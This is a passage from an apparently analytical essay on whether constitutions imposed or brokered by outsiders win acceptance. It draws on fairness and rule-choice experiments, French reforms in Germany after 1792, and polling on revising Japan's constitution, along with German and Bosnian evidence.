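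Konow considered a division fair if it rewarded people for what they controlled and not for luck. In some sessions every letter earned 50 cents, so a fair division followed the number of letters each worker had prepared. In other sessions both workers prepared ten letters, but their letters earned arbitrarily different rates. If one worker earned 70 cents a letter and the other 30, the account held $10, and the fair share was $5 each because they had done the same work.

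The third parties came close to this standard. When only the pay rates differed, they gave the better-paid worker 51 per cent on average, and seven out of eight split the money exactly in half. Better-paid workers who divided their own pair's money took 59 per cent. When the number of letters differed, the third parties were within half a percentage point of the fair share on average, while workers took about 13 points too much. All the dividers came from the same student body, so the gap is a reasonable estimate of the effect of giving an impartial third party a stake. Still, 45 per cent of the workers who divided their own pair's money took exactly the fair share.

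Konow also made the opposite change and took the stake away. After 36 workers had divided their own account, he paid them a fixed $3 to divide another pair's. One member of the new pair had the same high pay rate they had just had. Those who had been unfair the first time had taken 73 per cent for themselves on average, and they now gave the stranger with the high rate 59 per cent, although they gained nothing by it. Konow thinks they had persuaded themselves that the higher rate meant something. One wrote, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason."

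People may keep favouring a position they once held. Outside governments, too, already hold positions when they arrive. Britain's Labour government, for example, backed the German party that shared its views on public ownership. The parallel is loose, because Labour ministers may simply have thought public ownership was right for both countries.

### Third parties and grievances

Unlike the letter-folders, some of the 300 students in Croson and Konow's *Social Preferences and Moral Biases* (2009) had a reason to quarrel with each other. Either chance or the first player divided $10 between two players. Then, in a second stage that nobody had known about, another $20 was divided between the same two people. In some sessions the second player divided it, and in others a third student did, for a fixed fee of $20.

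The divider had to decide in advance for each of six possible first-stage results. If the first player had $8 and the second had $2, for example, they would end up equal at $15 each if the first player got $7 of the new money and the second got $13. Averaged over all six results, equality meant giving the first player $10. This is what the first player actually received on average:

| Who divided the first $10 | Third party divides the $20 | Second player divides the $20 |
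| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | $10.13 | $8.23 |
| The first player | $9.66 | $6.49 |

The third parties stayed close to an equal division in both conditions and agreed with one another much more than the second players did. When the first player had made the first division, 13 of the 30 second players gave less than the least generous third party.

The third parties were also less harsh. Second players gave 40 per cent less when the first player had chosen to hand over $4 or less than when chance had produced the same amounts, while third parties gave 24 per cent less. This is an argument for letting outsiders decide what happens to the supporters of a fallen regime, provided the outsiders are third parties. The United States had just fought Japan, so its position was closer to that of the second player.

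Being fair cost these third parties nothing. Croson and Konow describe earlier experiments in which many third parties paid their own money to punish someone who had treated a stranger unfairly. In one experiment the price was a dollar, which is a poor guide to what a government would give up to be fair to foreigners.

Impartial people can disagree about what is fair. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010) compared three ways of making people impartial. "Ideal observers" had no stake and no information about their position in society, "impartial spectators" were third parties who did know their position, and a third group had a stake but did not know which position would be theirs. The ideal observers proposed significantly more equal divisions than either other group. If knowing one's position is enough to change a third party's judgement, an official from a rich and victorious country may judge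 differently from an ideal observer even when that country has nothing to gain.

These experiments support the claim that people without a stake divide things more fairly, but the third parties also had two other advantages that theorists attribute to the ideal outsider. Their fixed fee meant that they had no aims of their own, and the experimenters told them what they needed to know about the people whose money they were dividing. The student recipients had to accept whatever the divider decided, so the experiments cannot show whether the losers would have accepted a fair division if they had been able to resist it.

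### Choosing a rule or having it imposed

A rule may also work better when the people under it chose it. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) cite earlier findings that farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules they wrote themselves, and that tax evasion is lower in Swiss cantons with more democratic participation. But people who write their own rules may have been more cooperative to begin with.

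To separate the two explanations, Dal Bó and colleagues put 276 Brown University students into groups of four. In each round, every student played a game with a random member of the group, and both chose whether to cooperate or defect. These were the points a player could win:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 50 | 10 |
| Player defects | 60 (48 with the fine) | 40 |

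With no fine, each player earned more by defecting, whatever the partner did, although both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected. By the tenth round only 7 per cent were cooperating. The groups then voted on whether to impose a 12-point fine on anyone who defected against a cooperating partner, which would cut the defector's payoff from 60 points to 48.

With the fine in force, a player gains 2 points by cooperating if the partner also cooperates, but loses 30 if the partner defects. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if the player is at least about 94 per cent sure that the partner will cooperate. Citizens face the same kind of coordination problem when a president breaks the constitution.

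A computer chose at random whether to count each group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won, and the computer broke ties. If it did not, it imposed or withheld the fine at random. The players then learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine was in force, and played ten more rounds.

It would still be misleading to compare whole groups. Supporters of the fine made up 76 per cent of the players in groups that adopted it by vote, but only 52 per cent where the computer imposed it, and supporters were more likely to cooperate in either case. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared people who had voted the same way. Two supporters should be alike on average whether or not the computer counted their votes, so any difference in their behaviour must come from how their group got the fine. These were the rates of cooperation in the first round after the vote:

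| How the player voted | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated much more when their group had chosen it, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Opponents behaved the same either way. In groups without a fine, 24 per cent of supporters cooperated whether or not the computer had counted the votes, so counting the votes did not by itself raise cooperation.

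After adjusting for how people had voted, Dal Bó and colleagues calculate that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it and by 36 when the computer imposed it. The imposed fine therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the benefit of the chosen one. 47 per cent of the players had voted against the fine, although without it an individual could never do better by cooperating. A group may reject a useful rule, so an outsider who imposes it could still leave the group better off.

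Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether the difference arose because players learned from the vote that other members of their group wanted the fine, which alone might have made them more confident of their partners. They report that this does not account for the difference.

*The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, casts some doubt on how widely the result applies. It adjusts for the mix of voters differently, by weighting each type's behaviour by its share of the whole population. In the 2010 experiment, 53 per cent of all players supported the fine. Applying that share to the first-round figures gives cooperation of about 63 per cent where groups chose the fine and 50 per cent where the computer imposed it, which leaves roughly 13 points of the original 22-point gap. The paper confirms the effect of choosing in the 2010 data but finds no such effect in another experiment, in which participants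 did real work and nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort.

One interpretation is that choosing a rule matters mainly when the rule works only if other people follow it too. If so, choosing the rule would matter more for a limit on presidential terms, which depends on citizens acting together, than for a clause that one official can carry out alone. This reading is tentative because the two experiments probably differed in other ways.

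The computer that enforced the rules in the 2010 experiment was also more impartial and reliable than most occupiers. It gained nothing from the rules, collected the fine every time, and stayed in place until the end of a session that lasted little more than half an hour. People might react worse to a foreign army that profits from its own rules. The experiment also never removed the enforcer, so it did not test the prediction, from the theory of self-enforcing constitutions, that imposed rules fail once the enforcer leaves.

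### French rule in Germany after 1792

French armies that occupied parts of Germany after 1792 stayed for years and changed how people could work, trade and own land. In much of the country, nobles and clergy were exempt from taxes and had their own courts, and guilds controlled who could enter most major occupations. Guild restrictions in Cologne and Aachen had delayed the use of new spinning and weaving machines. The French abolished guilds and the remains of serfdom in the territories they controlled and introduced a civil code that made everyone equal before the law.

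Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, treat this as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control decide which places receive a treatment. They argue that France occupied territory to defend itself and spread its revolution, and did not pick places that were about to grow. Their main comparison covers 13 territories west of the river Elbe, eight that France controlled for between three and 19 years and five that it never controlled. In an online appendix, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2010) explain that they used the borders drawn after 1815 and left out states too small for a meaningful calculation.

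There are no good income figures for these territories, so Acemoglu and colleagues measured prosperity by the percentage of people living in towns of more than 5,000 inhabitants:

| Year | Under French control at some point | Never under French control | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1750 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| 1900 | 43.6 | 35.6 | 8.0 |

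The occupied territories were already ahead in 1800, and their lead was slightly smaller in 1850. They pulled away only in the second half of the century. Acemoglu and colleagues explain the delay by arguing that open trades and equal laws mattered most once industrial technology reached Germany. This is plausible, but other causes could have been at work during those several decades.

Their statistical model associates each year of French rule with 0.63 percentage points more urbanisation by 1900, or about 12 points for the 19 years that France held the Rhineland. The margin of error is wide enough to include zero. When they tested 1850, 1875 and 1900 together, giving more weight to territories with more people, the p-value was 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they weighted every territory equally, it was 0.46, which is no evidence of an effect. The results therefore support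 the modest claim that the reforms did no visible lasting harm better than the claim that the reforms made these territories richer.

Acemoglu and colleagues also tried to show that the reforms, and not something else about French rule, caused the later growth. Some rulers had reformed for their own reasons, perhaps because their economies were already changing. To keep those choices from skewing the result, the researchers used the length of French rule to predict how much each territory would have reformed, then tested whether the predicted reforms were associated with later growth. They report sizeable benefits. The method is valid only if French rule affected later growth through the reforms alone, but French rule also brought war, plunder and new borders, which could also have affected growth.

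### The objections

Historians have published objections to both the statistical model and the causal claim. Geography could explain some of the result, since the French took the territories nearest to France, and some of these had coal. Acemoglu and colleagues got similar estimates when they left out the coal-producing Ruhr, and larger ones when they controlled for distance from Paris. Neither check rules out every advantage the west may have had.

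Prussian rule is a harder problem, because four of the eight occupied territories, including the Rhineland, belonged to Prussia after 1815, and their later growth may owe something to its government. To address this, Acemoglu and colleagues add six territories east of the Elbe, four of them Prussian, that France never ruled in this way. The results hold up when territories are weighted by population but remain weak when they are weighted equally. However, the researchers acknowledge that the eastern territories had much stronger feudal traditions, so they are not a close match for the Rhineland.

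Some German rulers also reformed without a French government. Baden adopted a version of the French civil code in 1810. Acemoglu and colleagues' index of reform counts how many years each reform had been in force, and by 1850 Baden scored higher on it than six of the eight occupied territories. They call such cases "defensive modernisation", and some of these rulers may have acted only because they feared invasion. If so, France influenced them too, but without taking control of their lawmaking.

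### What lasted after the French left

The French also served their own interests. They plundered the Rhineland, which the population resented, and Napoleon put relatives in charge of new states that served as buffers for France. He shared the revolutionaries' beliefs, but he also found conquered territory easier to control once he had broken the local elites. His pursuit of power therefore also helped anyone whom a guild had kept out of a trade. In terms of the earlier worked example, the outsider took its 3 and still left everyone else with more than the rulers would have given them, at least once the plunder stopped.

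When Napoleon fell, the old dynasties returned to Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel and reversed most of the reforms. Brunswick had restored its guilds by 1815 and did not abolish them again until 1864. Hanover lost the civil code in 1813 and had no equivalent until 1900. In the Rhineland, however, the reforms had created a new elite, which fought successfully to keep the French codes under Prussian rule.

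The length of French rule may be part of the reason, since the Rhineland had 19 years of it and Hanover only three. But Westphalia, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel each had six years, and only Westphalia, which went to Prussia, kept the abolition of guilds. The restored rulers of the other two brought guilds back. With so few cases this is only suggestive, but it fits the view that a reform lasts after the foreign power leaves when the next rulers have a reason to keep it.

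In an earlier version of the study, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009) wrote that their evidence did not support the idea that institutions cannot be "transplanted". That conclusion is fair for guilds and feudal dues, which a government can abolish by decree. But a constitution also requires political rivals to keep following its rules after they lose an election, and the French reforms did not test whether an outsider can bring that about.

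The French also had less reason than most occupiers to plan for their departure. They annexed the Rhineland in 1802 and expected to keep it, whereas MacArthur's staff knew that the Japanese would one day have to run their constitution alone. The French departure could have left the Rhineland's reforms without defenders. The reforms survived partly because the merchants and new owners who had gained from them stood to lose so much if the old order returned.

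## Surveys and amendments: whether the governed accept the text

Few people ever fight for the rules they live under, as the Rhineland's merchants did. Most occasionally answer surveys, vote for parties that have many other policies, and don't try to change the constitution. Survey answers and the record of amendments are therefore the main evidence on whether people in Japan, Germany and Bosnia have accepted constitutions that outsiders wrote, supervised or brokered.

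### Japanese opinion in 1945 and 1946

The Japanese government asked the public about reform before GHQ had drafted anything. In December 1945 its Bureau of Information reported on a survey of 287 people, 75 per cent of whom thought constitutional reform was necessary. The National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries* records that the most common request, from 70 people, was to limit the emperor's powers and expand parliament's. Another 57 wanted to abolish or reform the House of Peers.

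The best-known poll on the new text appeared in the Mainichi newspaper on 27 May 1946, less than three months after the cabinet published the draft as its own. Of the 2,000 people questioned, 85 per cent supported a symbolic emperor. Seventy per cent thought the renunciation of war was necessary, and 28 per cent did not.

The Mainichi chose its respondents from the educated classes, so these figures do not describe the whole country. If one adult in five belonged to those classes, 70 per cent support among them would amount to only 14 per cent of all adults, with the views of the other four-fifths unknown. Such faults were common at the time. Maeda's history of newspaper polling, *世論調査の変遷* (2018), describes early pollsters who tried to question as many people as possible, or recruited passers-by in the street. The poll is decent evidence that educated Japanese liked the text's contents, but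 because of the censorship it cannot show whether they would have accepted its American authorship.

### Later polls

Since then, newspapers have repeatedly polled the public on whether to amend the constitution and whether to change Article 9. DefenceTalk's *Most support Article 9 while Divided on Amendment* (2001) and Pacific Sentinel (2017) reproduce older results. Masu's column *国際社会の変化語らず、いつまでも「護憲ありき」の左派論調は超少数派* (2026), which favours revision, compares the polls of spring 2026.

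| Poll | Amend the constitution | Do not amend | Article 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asahi, 2001 | 47% | Not reported | 74% would leave it as it is |
| Mainichi, 2016 | 42% | 42% | 52% against revising it |
| Mainichi, 2017 | 48% | 33% | 46% against, 30% for |
| Kyodo, 2026 | 69% | 31% | 48% against, 50% for |
| Yomiuri, 2026 | 57% | 40% | 48% would keep the ban on armed forces, 47% would change it |
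| Asahi, 2026 | 49% | 44% | 63% would keep it |

In every poll that asked both questions, fewer people wanted to change Article 9 than wanted some amendment. Newspapers' results for the same year differ partly because their methods do. Kyodo polled by post and counted people who "somewhat" favoured a change, and its two answers add up to 100 per cent, so it shows no undecided respondents. Jiji Press interviewed people face to face in May 2026 and found 53.2 per cent in favour. According to Adnkronos' *TOKYO REPORT* (2026), support was about 60 per cent among people in their forties to sixties but below half among younger and older people.

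The governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) proposes to keep the wording of Article 9 and add a clause recognising the Self-Defense Forces. In the Yomiuri poll, 60 per cent supported the proposal and 35 per cent opposed it. The Asahi also found majority support for the clause, by 52 per cent to 40, although 63 per cent of its respondents wanted to keep Article 9. People can hold both views if they see the clause as describing forces that already exist. When the Mainichi asked about the clause without mentioning the LDP, 43 per cent were in favour, 24 per cent were against and 31 per cent did not know.

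Poll results on an emergency clause differ much more. In the Kyodo poll, 84 per cent welcomed letting legislators stay on if a disaster made an election difficult (The Straits Times' *Over 70% say first-ever constitutional change in Japan needs broad consensus*). The Mainichi offered five answers, and J-CAST's *憲法改正論議、議員も国民も「勉強不足」か* (2026) reports that only 17 per cent chose one that included longer terms. The largest group, 38 per cent, did not know. Many people evidently had no settled opinion and responded to how the question was put.

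Few people see the constitution as urgent. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan’s Constitution for a New Era*, cites a survey by the University of Tokyo and the Asahi in which 1 per cent named it as the issue that most deserved priority. In an NHK poll in April, 24 per cent wanted the debate on revision to have priority, and 52 per cent thought other matters should come first. Sakaiya concludes that agreeing with a proposal is different from wanting politicians to pursue it. A Yomiuri poll is a partial exception, with 71 per cent wanting the parties to debate the constitution more actively, according to Asia Today's *日국민 개헌 찬성 57%…요미우리 여론조사*. But people could favour more debate in that poll without ranking it against other matters, as NHK had asked them to do.

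### Why the text has never changed

Amending Japan's constitution takes a two-thirds vote in both houses and then a referendum, so 83 of the upper house's 248 members can block a change. Until 2010 Japan also had no law in force on how to hold the referendum, and even a united parliament would first have had to agree on one.

Conservatives first campaigned for revision when the occupation ended, but they were divided. *50年代改憲論と新聞論説（1952－1957年）*, a study of newspaper editorials from the 1950s, describes how Yoshida avoided amending the constitution while rearming Japan gradually. His conservative rivals wanted to amend it openly, partly to set themselves apart from him. The Socialists opposed any revision, and in the February 1955 election they and their allies won just over a third of the lower house, enough to block an amendment. That November, Yoshida's opponents united with his party to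 form the LDP, which has wanted revision ever since and has governed for most of that time.

Each side also had something to lose by reopening the text. The left feared that a conservative majority might weaken Article 9 and the guarantees of individual rights. Conservatives had kept the throne, and those who followed Yoshida also found Article 9 useful because it gave them a reason to refuse the larger, costlier army that the United States wanted from the early 1950s. Elkins and colleagues credit this balance for the text's survival. It explains the first decades better than the present, because the left has shrunk and most conservatives now want to spend more on defence.

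Governments also reinterpreted Article 9 without amending it. In June 1946 Yoshida told the House of Representatives that the article renounced war even in self-defence, as the National Diet Library records. Eight years later his government created the Self-Defense Forces. In 1991 a Japanese diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that revision might take two-thirds of parliament but "only one lawyer is needed to reinterpret it" (*Fewer Japanese Now Back Peace Constitution*).

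### The Sunagawa case

The Sunagawa case was the most important court test of this practice. In July 1957 demonstrators entered an American air base near Tokyo to protest a plan to extend its runway into the town of Sunagawa, and prosecutors charged seven of them with trespass. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in March 1959. It reasoned that by allowing American troops to stay, Japan was keeping the "war potential" that Article 9 forbids, so the special law protecting their bases was invalid.

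The prosecutors appealed directly to the Supreme Court, which unanimously overturned the acquittals that December. The judges held that Article 9 had not taken away Japan's right to defend itself, and that "war potential" meant forces under Japan's own command. They declined to decide whether the security treaty with the United States was constitutional. They said such a political question belonged to the cabinet, parliament and ultimately the voters, unless the treaty was clearly unconstitutional. They did not rule on the Self-Defense Forces. A month later Kishi signed the revised treaty that led to the protests of 1960.

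The United States wrote the ban on armed forces, but 13 years later, in 1959, it had bases in Japan to protect and was seeking a narrow reading of the ban. American cables that researchers found from 2008 onwards show that the ambassador, a nephew of General MacArthur, urged Japan's foreign minister to take the case directly to the Supreme Court. The ambassador also reported discussing the case's timing with the chief justice. In 2024 a Tokyo court rejected former defendants' claim that these contacts had made their trial unfair.

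The Supreme Court had left the matter to the voters, but they never voted on it directly. In 2014 Shinzo Abe's government reinterpreted Article 9 again, to allow Japan in limited cases to help an ally under attack, and its supporters cited the Sunagawa judgment.

Public opinion mostly followed the government's reinterpretations of Article 9. Sakaiya recalls in *Repensar la Constitución de Japón*, the fuller Spanish version of his essay, that in 1954 many people doubted whether the Self-Defense Forces were constitutional. They also resisted the first deployments abroad in the 1990s and the change of 2014, but came to accept each once it was in force. By 2022, 78 per cent told the Asahi that the forces did not violate the constitution. In the Yomiuri's 2026 poll, 43 per cent wanted to go on dealing with Article 9 through interpretation, 38 per cent wanted to amend it because interpretation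 had reached its limit, and only 12 per cent wanted governments to follow it strictly.

In 1968 the constitutional scholar Naoki Kobayashi warned that Article 9 might lose its force without a change in wording, and Sakaiya thinks this has happened. This also makes the article a weaker focal point for protest. If most people already accept armed forces that the text appears to forbid, a prime minister who goes a little further does not commit a breach obvious enough to set off mass protests. Article 9 has still constrained governments somewhat, since they have had to defend each new step in parliament and could not take several at once.

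### The revision campaign of 2025–2026

Sanae Takaichi, who has long supported revising the constitution, became prime minister in October 2025 in coalition with the Japan Innovation Party. The coalition agreement called for a joint council to draft an amendment to Article 9. In the February 2026 election, her Liberal Democratic Party alone won two-thirds of the seats in the lower house.

The coalition lacks a simple majority in the 248-seat upper house, so it would need at least 42 more votes to reach two-thirds. The Straits Times counted enough sympathetic members in other parties to make that total possible, but they would have to agree on a text.

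The coalition partners have not agreed on an amendment themselves. The LDP would keep both paragraphs of Article 9 and add a clause on the Self-Defense Forces. The JIP would replace the second paragraph, which bans armed forces and denies Japan the right of belligerency, with a provision for a national defence force. The two parties began talks in October, and Takaichi wants a joint proposal before February 2027 (Report's *Japan's coalition opens talks on constitutional status of armed forces* (2026)). In April, she had told the LDP's convention that she hoped to have an amendment proposal "in sight" by the next convention. According to Japan Today, the party then moved the next convention up to February to avoid local elections, which shortened her timetable.

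An emergency clause has advanced further. By July, parliament had an outline that would extend legislators' terms or let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law. But the LDP has not set up a committee to draft the articles, although the JIP has asked for one. In November the lower house's commission on the constitution turned to Article 9. *平和主義の核心は９条* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata, reports that the LDP's Yoshitaka Shindo defended the new clause as a way to strengthen deterrence. *Japan Constitution at Critical Juncture 80 Years On* (2026), a Jiji report from the same month, found little progress towards consensus and no lively national debate.

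### Foreign authorship as a reason to amend

Another reason some supporters give for revision is that Americans wrote the text. In Shimbun Akahata's *イチからわかる憲法９条* (2026), an LDP legislator calls the constitution "unnatural" for an independent sovereign state, and the nationalist party Sanseito repeatedly makes the same complaint. Takaichi speaks of a revision that the Japanese people themselves initiate.

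The history behind this complaint is largely sound, but it does not help to decide what to change. GHQ's officers drafted the article on marriage as well as Article 9, and few people propose rewriting the marriage article because of who wrote it. The LDP's own amendment would keep all the American wording of Article 9. Most voters are not thinking about authorship either. In the Kyodo poll, 60 per cent of those who supported revision said that the constitution no longer suited the times, and 22 per cent wanted to add new rights, duties and rules.

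Governing politicians also have an interest in the outcome. An emergency clause would let the cabinet make law by decree, and the clause on the Self-Defense Forces would remove a legal doubt about forces the cabinet already commands. Both changes may be wise, but they would loosen limits on the people proposing them, and those limits are not mistaken just because foreigners wrote them.

Tsuneo Kitamura, an LDP member of the upper house, has a better argument. According to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026), he called it "extremely abnormal" that nobody had ever consulted the Japanese people on whether to revise the constitution. He is right that they have never had a referendum on the constitution, partly because Yoshida's government turned one down. But his argument supports holding a vote, not any particular amendment,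 because voters would also exercise their authority over the text by rejecting the LDP's clause.

Defenders of the constitution reply that the Japanese public welcomed it and has lived with it for eighty years. About 14,000 people rallied outside parliament to protect it on its anniversary, 3 November 2026. The parties' support for Article 9, though, has changed with circumstances. In 1946 Yoshida, a conservative, read it as renouncing even defensive war. The Communist Sanzo Nosaka argued for keeping the right of self-defence, and his party voted against the constitution. Today the Communists are among Article 9's firmest defenders, and Yoshida's successors want to add to it. The Communists have clearly come to accept the article, though it also suits their opposition to the American alliance.

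### Germany's amendments

The German parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times since 1949. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, as in Japan, but not the referendum that Japan also requires. The two-thirds requirement alone therefore cannot explain why Japan's text has never changed. The Basic Law is more detailed, especially on federal powers and finance, so ordinary policy changes more often require an amendment. The major German parties have also been more willing to agree on one.

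Rearmament shows the difference best. Japan and West Germany both decided to build new armed forces in the 1950s. Japan passed ordinary laws and reinterpreted Article 9, while West Germany amended the Basic Law in 1954 and 1956. The Social Democrats voted for the second amendment, which put the new army under parliamentary control. The German text still describes what the state does, and a large majority of legislators openly approved the change.

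West Germans grew attached to the Basic Law slowly. In March 1949, while the Parliamentary Council was still drafting it, the Allensbach polling institute found that 40 per cent of West Germans were indifferent to the future constitution. Ten years later, for their book *The Civic Culture*, the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba asked people in five countries what made them proud of their nation. Only 7 per cent of West Germans mentioned their political institutions, compared with 85 per cent of Americans. By 1978 the West German figure had risen to about 31 per cent. In the following decade, philosophers and politicians argued over "constitutional patriotism", loyalty to the Basic Law instead of to the nation.

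The rise in pride followed decades of peace and economic growth, so it is hard to tell whether people came to value the constitution or the prosperity they enjoyed under it. East Germans joined West Germany in 1990 without a referendum on the Basic Law. They had voted that March mainly for parties that promised quick unification, which showed more support for joining West Germany than for its constitution.

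### Bosnia's divided opinion

Bosnia's constitution has been amended only once, on Brčko, but that is not a sign that Bosnians are content with it. When Gerard Toal, John O'Loughlin and Dino Djipa surveyed 2,000 Bosnians about constitutional change in 2005, opinions differed sharply by community. Bosniaks were the most in favour of a stronger central state, while Serbs mostly wanted to preserve the powers of Republika Srpska.

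A national average can hide the division between Bosnia's communities. Of every 100 Bosnians, roughly 50 are Bosniaks, 31 are Serbs and 15 are Croats. If 40 of the Bosniaks, five of the Serbs and seven of the Croats wanted a stronger central government, a poll would show 52 per cent support, although only one Serb in six agreed. A majority for the present system could likewise include almost no Bosniaks. A survey of acceptance in Bosnia therefore has to report each community separately, and even then it leaves out people who belong to none of the three or refuse to choose.

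### Whether silence counts as consent

Leaving a constitution unamended is evidence of consent only if people who objected to it had a reasonable chance of changing it. Bosnians lack that chance because three delegates in the upper house can block an amendment that most people want.

Japan has had free elections since the occupation ended, but the lack of amendments does not show whether most people accept the constitution, because a simple majority is not enough to change it. If both houses split exactly as the Yomiuri poll did, 57 per cent of members would vote for a change, and it would fail because it needs two-thirds. GHQ's February draft already contained both the two-thirds vote and the referendum, so treating eighty years without an amendment as consent lets the outside drafter decide how hard it should be to refuse the text.

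The polls on priorities suggest that few Japanese voters are frustrated by the lack of an amendment. But many of them are satisfied because governments have reinterpreted Article 9, so they have accepted the constitution as governments apply it more than the words GHQ wrote. Habit probably plays a part too. Someone born after 1947 has never lived under any other constitution, and may support this one without comparing it with an alternative.

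Germany's record is stronger evidence of consent. Elected politicians have been able to amend the Basic Law, have done so often, and have kept most of the institutions of 1949. However, the Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects human dignity, democracy or the division into states. German citizens have also never voted on the text, so the consent comes from their representatives, including the state governments, which hold seats in the Bundesrat and benefit from keeping it.
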